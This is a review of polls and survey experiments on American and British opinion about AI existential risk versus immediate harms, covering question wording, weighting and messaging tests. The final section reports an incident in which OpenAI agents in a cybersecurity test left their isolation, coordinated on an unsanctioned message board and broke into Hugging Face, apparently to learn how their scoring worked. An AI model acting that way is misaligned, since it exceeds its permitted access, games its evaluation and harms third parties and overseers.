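# Polls and messaging experiments on what moves public opinion about AI risk

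## How polls measure worry about AI, and how much they find

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked people how worried they are about artificial intelligence (AI) and what they want governments to do about it. The worries fall into two broad groups. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or that people expect soon, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. Most of the evidence is American, and much of it comes from groups that want more regulation. For example, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, announced in 2023 that it planned to poll the public and use the results to press lawmakers to act (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*).

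A poll measures the share of people who give a certain answer at a certain time. A survey experiment measures how much a message or a question's wording changes people's answers. Researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the version.

The polling company YouGov ran two polls on pausing AI development in April 2023, just after technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some of it. In the first poll, 69% of Americans supported a pause. In the second, later that month, 61% of those who saw the same wording did. YouGov pointed out that the first poll came soon after the letter, but it had also changed the order of the questions and the population it sampled, so we can't tell which of these explains the drop. The second poll also included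 an experiment in which each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the signatories' fears and 60% with the critics' reply added. YouGov concluded that wording mattered little. But with some 330 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is more than seven points, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

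### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Pew Research Center (2025) uses a probability panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Its June 2025 survey reached 5,023 adults. YouGov and AIPI, which supply many of the figures below, use opt-in panels of people who volunteered to take surveys. These panels are cheap and fast, but volunteers may differ from other people in ways nobody has measured.

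Pollsters use weighting to correct for the differences they can measure between a sample and the population. If people without a degree make up 40% of the sample and 60% of the population, each of them counts one and a half times. Weighting makes the sample resemble the population on the chosen traits, but the result is less precise because it depends more on fewer people's answers.

Weighting can widen a poll's margin of error considerably, as a June 2026 survey of likely voters shows. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported the survey in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), giving a margin of ±4.2 points for 1,007 respondents. For a simple random sample, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,007 respondents, that comes to ±3.1 points at p = 0.5, where the margin is widest. The ratio of the two margins,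 squared, is the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of the estimate. Here it is about 1.85, using unrounded figures. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545, which means the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size. If the same design effect holds for the roughly 339 Republicans in the survey, their margin is about ±7 points.

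This is common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults, which widens the margin of error from ±2.7 to ±3.48 percentage points. In a spring 2026 survey by YouGov (2026), the weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not bad questions or bias in who joins a panel. AIPI defends its panels with a 2023 check in which YouGov put some of the same questions to its own panel and got similar answers. This is mildly reassuring, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could not have detected a bias shared by people who volunteer for panels.

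### The two long-running series

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) puts the share who were more concerned at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the same years. Pew published the latest figures in August 2026 but did the interviews on June 22–28, so the figures cannot reflect later events.

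The whole rise took place between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Answers barely changed over the next three years, while AI systems improved enormously. Some people may still have changed their minds during that time. Park reports that concern among young adults kept climbing, and the question can't detect a shift from slight to extreme concern.

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The early figures come from YouGov's two April 2023 polls. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the late 2024 figure, and YouGov published those for March 2025, June 2025 and spring 2026.

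| Fieldwork | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 46% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 14% | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 45% |

By spring 2026, fear of extinction had risen sharply since early 2025, but not since 2023. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 could just about be due to chance, since the margin of error on a difference between two polls of this size is almost six points. The rise from 37% to 45% exceeds that margin. Nobody has a tested explanation for the dip between 2023 and 2026. One possibility is that the 2023 figures were high because the polls were taken in the weeks when the open letter was in the news.

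Another factor is the surrounding questions. In the big April 2023 poll, the question came after one about a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics objected that this had primed people. In response, YouGov moved the pause question to the end of its second poll, asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Concern was again 46%, but YouGov had changed several things at once, and effects in opposite directions could have canceled out. In the 2026 survey, the question came late in a long series about AI, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, job loss and a dozen other dangers.

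Later polls were taken in a changed news climate. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, concern among liberals is 61%, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives has not changed.

### Concerned, or expecting it?

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) objected that people who say they are "somewhat concerned" about extinction could mean at least three things: that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sincerely be very concerned, given what is at stake.

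YouGov's own figures support them. In its second 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% likely and 46% concerned. Concern therefore isn't simply a measure of perceived likelihood. The answers are also logically inconsistent, since 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but only 43% were concerned about its end in general. Naming a cause makes a danger easier to picture, and people report more concern about it. Naming AI may raise reported concern a little in the same way. When YouGov asked in another survey about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, slightly below the 2026 figure for AI, though the gap is within the margin of error.

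Elsey and Moss asked about anxiety and likelihood separately in a poll of 2,444 American adults on April 14, 2023. They estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about any kind of negative effect from AI. In the same poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The YouGov question that produced the 44% figure that month set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

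Polls that ask people for a numerical probability are hard to interpret. In a June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. All three numbers are accurate, so campaigners and skeptics can each quote the one that suits them. Rethink Priorities also doubted that respondents fully understood what their percentages implied.

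Answers to more recent likelihood questions vary just as widely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll of May 29–June 3, 2026. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. By contrast, a YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025 led Android Central (2025) to run a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same YouGov poll, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many respondents were probably agreeing with whatever scenario they were shown, although the two views are compatible, since AI could kill people without being more intelligent than they are.

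### Scales, labels and lists

Small differences in the answer options also change the total. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025, a few weeks after YouGov's 43%. Domination is a milder outcome than extinction, which accounts for some of the gap. But Verasight also offered three concerned answers (somewhat, very, extremely) and only one unconcerned answer, while YouGov offers two of each. Counting only Verasight's top two answers gives 41%.

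The wording of the middle option also affects the results. Two weeks before Pew's 2026 survey, AIPI asked likely voters whether they were "more excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks". It found 56% more concerned and 18% more excited, compared with 52% and 9% in Pew's survey. Pew's middle answer, equally concerned and excited, drew 37% of people, while AIPI's, "totally neutral", drew 19%. Mixed feelings are more common than total neutrality, so more people choose a side on AIPI's scale. The two surveys also covered different populations, so their concern figures are close partly by luck.

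How the question describes AI may matter more than any of this. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss left out that phrase and offered a finer set of answers, and 48% leaned toward more good than harm. They suspected that Monmouth's description made people think of hostile machines, but they did not test this with an experiment, and the different answer options could explain some of the gap.

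General unease about AI and fear of extinction are also most common in different age groups. In AIPI's 2026 survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those 65 and over. In YouGov's 2023 question about extinction, it fell with age, from 60% of adults under 30 to 30% of the oldest group. The surveys were three years apart, but a reversal that large is good reason not to treat "concerned about AI" as a measure of existential worry.

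All the figures so far come from polls that mentioned AI to respondents. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% picked AI. Only 38% picked climate change, well below its unprompted share, so prompting seems to raise the figure for AI in particular. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether AI does not occur to people until someone suggests it or whether they fear looking silly if they raise it themselves.

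The American results follow the same pattern. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war. In a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on such risks, about 7% of Americans named AI without being shown a list. When Elsey and Moss allowed only one choice in 2023, 4% chose AI.

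### Agreement with the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and company leaders, which called on the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, as it does with other large dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Rethink Priorities polled American adults about the statement on June 2–3 and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When the same people were asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. A YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for AIPI on July 18–21 found that 70% agreed with the statement, with a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points.

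An 11-point gap is too wide to be sampling error. The most likely cause is the neutral option in Rethink Priorities' question, which 12% took. Without those people, 59 of the remaining 85 points are agreement, or 69%. That is close to AIPI's figure, but the neutral option explains the gap only if AIPI's respondents had no comparable way to abstain. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,407 adults through Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, and used a statistical model to project their answers onto the adult population. AIPI polled voters, who tend to be older, and in Rethink Priorities' data the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree. AIPI's other questions dealt with catastrophes and slowing AI down, and any that came earlier could have influenced the answers. Dividing the 11 points among these possible causes would require an experiment that varies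 one of them at a time.

Agreeing with the sentence also commits a respondent to very little, because it mentions no policy or tradeoff. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not carry over to specific measures. In that same June poll, 68% of adults said they worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or less. Respondents who disagreed with the sentence did not always doubt the risk. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) summarizes a follow-up in which the objection that other priorities mattered more was more common than the objection that AI would not cause extinction.

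## Extinction warnings compared with messages about everyday harms

Campaigners for more AI regulation disagree about whether to warn of extinction or talk about immediate harms such as job loss. Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, and that they don't persuade anyone because most people find extinction remote or unbelievable. Both objections are claims about how the warnings affect people, so testing them takes experiments as well as polls.

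### Do the warnings distract people?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how societies assess extreme risks, replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks AI governance suffers when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) gets outsized attention.

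Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses for all three before collecting data.

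The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a short lead text, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing.

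| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
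| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upward because they tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of those would look real by chance alone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most of the estimated effects for immediate harms are also positive, which is the opposite of what would happen if the headlines distracted people from those harms, but only one remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

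In the second experiment, the near exception, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This drop was clearly significant before the adjustment and just missed the threshold afterward. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11, and it is better evidence because it was larger and each participant rated every harm instead of one picked at random. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. Chance is a simpler explanation for the difference than nationality, although half the people in the second experiment were British and may have reacted differently.

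Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the ratings, because participants rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, and someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it.

The results show only what individuals believed just after reading some headlines, so they don't settle the whole dispute. Newspapers, funders and legislators have limited time, and a hearing on superintelligence could still displace one on biased algorithms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants also answered questions about signing a petition for responsible AI development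 and, in the second experiment, about supporting AI policies. The paper's main text gives no results for either, so its conclusion concerns beliefs about risk, not willingness to act.

Survey data from outside the experiments support the same conclusion. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* asked Americans how far they agreed with several positions on AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. A position focused on ethical problems averaged 1.4, and the view that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. People who agreed with one risk-focused position tended to agree with the others, though some of this correlation may come from people who agree with whatever they are shown. But agreement with the ethical position fell to 1.0 when it came with a dismissal of "speculative" harms, which suggests that many people don't see the two worries as competing.

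### What a ranking of messages measures

Even if extinction warnings do no harm to other causes, they may be a poor way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are. Its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They believe AI could cause extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they think campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead.

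The study's main evidence is a MaxDiff test, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a set. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans from opt-in panels on October 20–21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages.

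The simplest score for a message in such a test is (B − W)/N, where B is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, W is the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and N is the number of times it appeared. Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so the test ranks them fairly precisely.

Messaging about jobs ranked first and messaging about children second, with the three messages about children doing about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

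The method avoids a problem with rating scales, on which people often call everything important, but its scores are relative. Whenever one message gains a point, another loses one, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people. The test had no control group and did not measure people's opinions of regulation before or after they saw the messages. A person can find a message about jobs more compelling because they already agree with it, in which case it would do little to change their opinion.

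Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme, so one message can change a theme's result a lot. In the mental health theme, a first-person line about an AI therapist that had left the speaker unsure what was real did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages about equally often as best and as worst. A different set of extinction messages could have done better or worse than the three tested. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few messages but still conclude that theme matters more than wording.

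They give three psychological reasons for the poor showing of extinction:

- Terror management theory holds that people reminded of their own death become defensive and dismiss the message.
- Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast growth compounds, which makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic.
- The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

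The authors say they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. The first mechanism fits their ranking poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are also reminders of death, yet they scored above messages about inequality. The authors also recommend talking about children, partly because focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised belief in catastrophe, which should not have happened if people dismissed extinction warnings out of defensiveness.

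The self-reference effect is a better explanation, since most people have a job or know a child. The paper uses it to answer the objection that the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved opinion by depicting nuclear war, arguing that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. But inequality and mental health are also part of ordinary life, and messages about them did poorly in the test.

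### Messages about jobs, with a control group

If jobs are the most mobilizing theme, a message about jobs should make people more likely to act than no message would. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced version of a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI, while a control group read no statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Respondents could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read.

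In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. This suggests that part of the effect came from getting people to think about the subject at all.

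The pessimistic statement did not significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition on Change.org. The other two reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 points. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government took place in between and may have obscured a small effect.

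These results fit poorly with a simple reading of the MaxDiff ranking. Jobs beat every other theme when people chose what would move them to act, yet a warning about jobs did not move people to sign. The wording, countries and year all differed, so this doesn't directly refute the ranking. A possible explanation comes from Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

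Making the danger seem closer does not appear to increase worry or support for policy responses. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment with 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told some participants that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more worried about technology causing unemployment, but had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The earlier dates generally caused no more worry than 2060.

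According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a forecast of imminent upheaval. They did the survey in March 2024, when the nearest forecast date was less than two years away. But with about 600 people per group, one forecast can reach significance and another miss it even if their real effects are the same.

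A stronger claim might have a larger effect, but campaigners would need to be able to defend it. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans and tested a political advertisement saying that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the figure had no credible basis. The response to a claim of 75% job losses doesn't show how people would respond to an ordinary forecast. The same goes for extinction messages that state a very high probability of doom.

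### Where the extinction argument loses people

Reactions to the 2023 CAIS statement give some idea of what people object to in extinction warnings. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. It then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and one answer could count under several reasons.

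The most common objection, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought AI would stay under human control, and another 9% pointed to its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

The statement itself may have provoked the most common objection, because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents rejected that comparison, though one added that the risks of AI were still worth considering. A campaigner could drop the comparison and keep the warning. Rethink Priorities proposed experiments to test the statement with and without the other dangers, and with and without the word "extinction".

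Among respondents who disagreed, 43% of those younger than the median age said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Many named climate change. This may help explain why young adults in the polls were the most afraid of extinction from AI but also the most likely to reject the CAIS statement. They may take the danger seriously but consider other problems more important.

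Those who said "not yet" often saw no reason to worry because AI was still weak. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. AI has improved so much since 2023 that fewer people may now give this reason. Rethink Priorities suggested that campaigners stress urgency, or explain why preparation has to start early. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that campaigners shouldn't rely on a nearer date alone, although their study tested job loss, not extinction.

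Rethink Priorities noted that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Someone who dislikes the statement for its tone might cite climate change instead, and answering that point would not win them over.

### Evidence that extinction warnings can persuade

Several studies report large changes in opinion after people hear the case for existential risk, but most have no control group. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions.

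About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, a net change of two people. It had almost no room to rise because nearly everyone already agreed. Strong agreement had more room, and rose from 73% to 85%. The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

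Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. This pattern would be expected if the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others. But newcomers might also be more inclined to give the answer the speaker seemed to want, and a before-and-after design can't distinguish people who were persuaded from people who were being polite. A control group that heard a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people take the survey twice. Because the audience had chosen to attend, the result is also weak evidence about people who would never go to such a talk.

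An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, has the same weakness. It gave all its American and Dutch participants the same material and compared their answers before and after. The pilot in *Effective AI Outreach* is even weaker because it relied on people's own reports of how they had changed. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, where people gave two separate answers, only 33% raised their estimate after an hour. The audiences and questions differed, but asking people whether a text affected them encourages them to say yes.

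*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* provides better evidence, from an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment had a control group and three other groups, whose participants each read one article saying that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, one on promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

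All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not significant. Readers of the hopeful article tended to think that regulation would work, which may be why it did well despite causing less fear. The frightening article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. It also increased the share of people who rated existential risk as extremely high, from 2% to 9%.

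Johanna urges caution, having tested many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so other differences between the articles could explain why some did better. That problem does not affect the main comparison with the control group, which showed that reading about catastrophic risk made people more supportive of regulation, at least for the length of the survey. The articles had this effect without appealing to jobs or children, which is evidence against the view that the public can't engage with the subject.

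Campaigns also have a strategic reason to mention extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that it might produce little more than age limits. A campaign that never mentions extinction could win everything it asks for without reducing the risk of extinction.

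Campaigners can combine extinction warnings with messages about everyday harms. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to rate messages moment by moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with jobs and harm to children and ends with catastrophe.

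## What incidents and demonstrations of AI capability do to opinion

Engagious recommends a story with an incident in the middle, meaning a real event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

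### Focus groups hear about the break-in

Engagious ran its dial tests in two rounds, on July 28–29 and on August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. To make catastrophe believable, the first script cited warnings from three heads of AI companies: Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

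More details of the break-in came out between the rounds, so the firm replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of what had happened and why it was worrying. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before the session. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

The break-in was only one of several changes to the script. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not recognized in themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Either change could have made people more receptive to the warning about catastrophe. No group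 heard the new script without the break-in, so the results don't isolate its effect.

Focus groups are also small, and participants hear each other's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their ratings, so others can't check how large the effect was. It doesn't say who paid for the tests, and no sponsor appears to be on the public record. The client probably wanted regulation, since the firm's summary explains how to win support for it.

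Even if the break-in changed minds, it may not have changed views on policy. Participants in the first round already supported six proposals, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That left little room for support to rise. Conservatives in the second round accepted regulation grudgingly and, as before, preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

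The opposing script was also weak. It promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe much of it. After a real incident, a company would probably dispute the account of the incident instead, for example by saying that it happened during a test and that the problem has been fixed. In its summary, Engagious doesn't report testing that kind of reply.

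### National polls in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The gap between this and the 45% in YouGov's spring survey doesn't show that fear soared, because YouGov asks whether AI "will" end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially" threaten human survival, which is much easier to be concerned about. Verasight's question about AI dominating humans had produced 69% a year before the break-in. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its survival question.

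Another question did have an earlier figure. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% thought so and 34% thought the opposite. The large rise therefore came before the break-in, and there was no further rise after it.

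A large rise in the national figure is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The March poll reached 1,397 adults through randomly dialed phone numbers and had a margin of error of ±3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference between the two polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points. The true change was probably between a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 2.7.

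The question about daily life is also a poor test of this incident, because someone could read about the break-in, become afraid of a future catastrophe, and still expect AI to be useful at work and at home. The survival question would be ideal for measuring a change in opinion, but only the daily-life question has an earlier result to compare with.

Other polls that month also found widespread fear. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow development, not stop it. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. In the poll for Jain's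 article, taken just before the break-in, only 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. The difference doesn't show a rise in fear either, because seeing a moderate chance of extinction is a weaker claim than calling it likely.

Of these pollsters, only YouGov had asked a comparable question about extinction in earlier years. The table shows its September figures, split by ideology, beside the others.

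| Question | Before the break-in | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 73% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | – | about two-thirds |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
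| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years. The flat trend among conservatives seems to conflict with the dial tests, where the break-in supposedly won them over. The two results are compatible if most conservatives had never heard about the break-in, or had heard about it without Engagious's explanation. The effect may also have faded after the sessions, as the effects of Battiston and colleagues' political messages did within two months.

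Party politics may explain part of the rise in worry among liberals. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that overall confidence in AI was about 46% in an August 2026 survey, barely changed since late 2024, but that the party with more confidence in 2024 now had less. If people are adjusting their views of AI to match their party, worry can rise in one group without any incident causing it.

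### The break-in was not the only news

The break-in was not the most recent event before the September polls. Shortly before Politico published its results on September 16, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk after the resignation.

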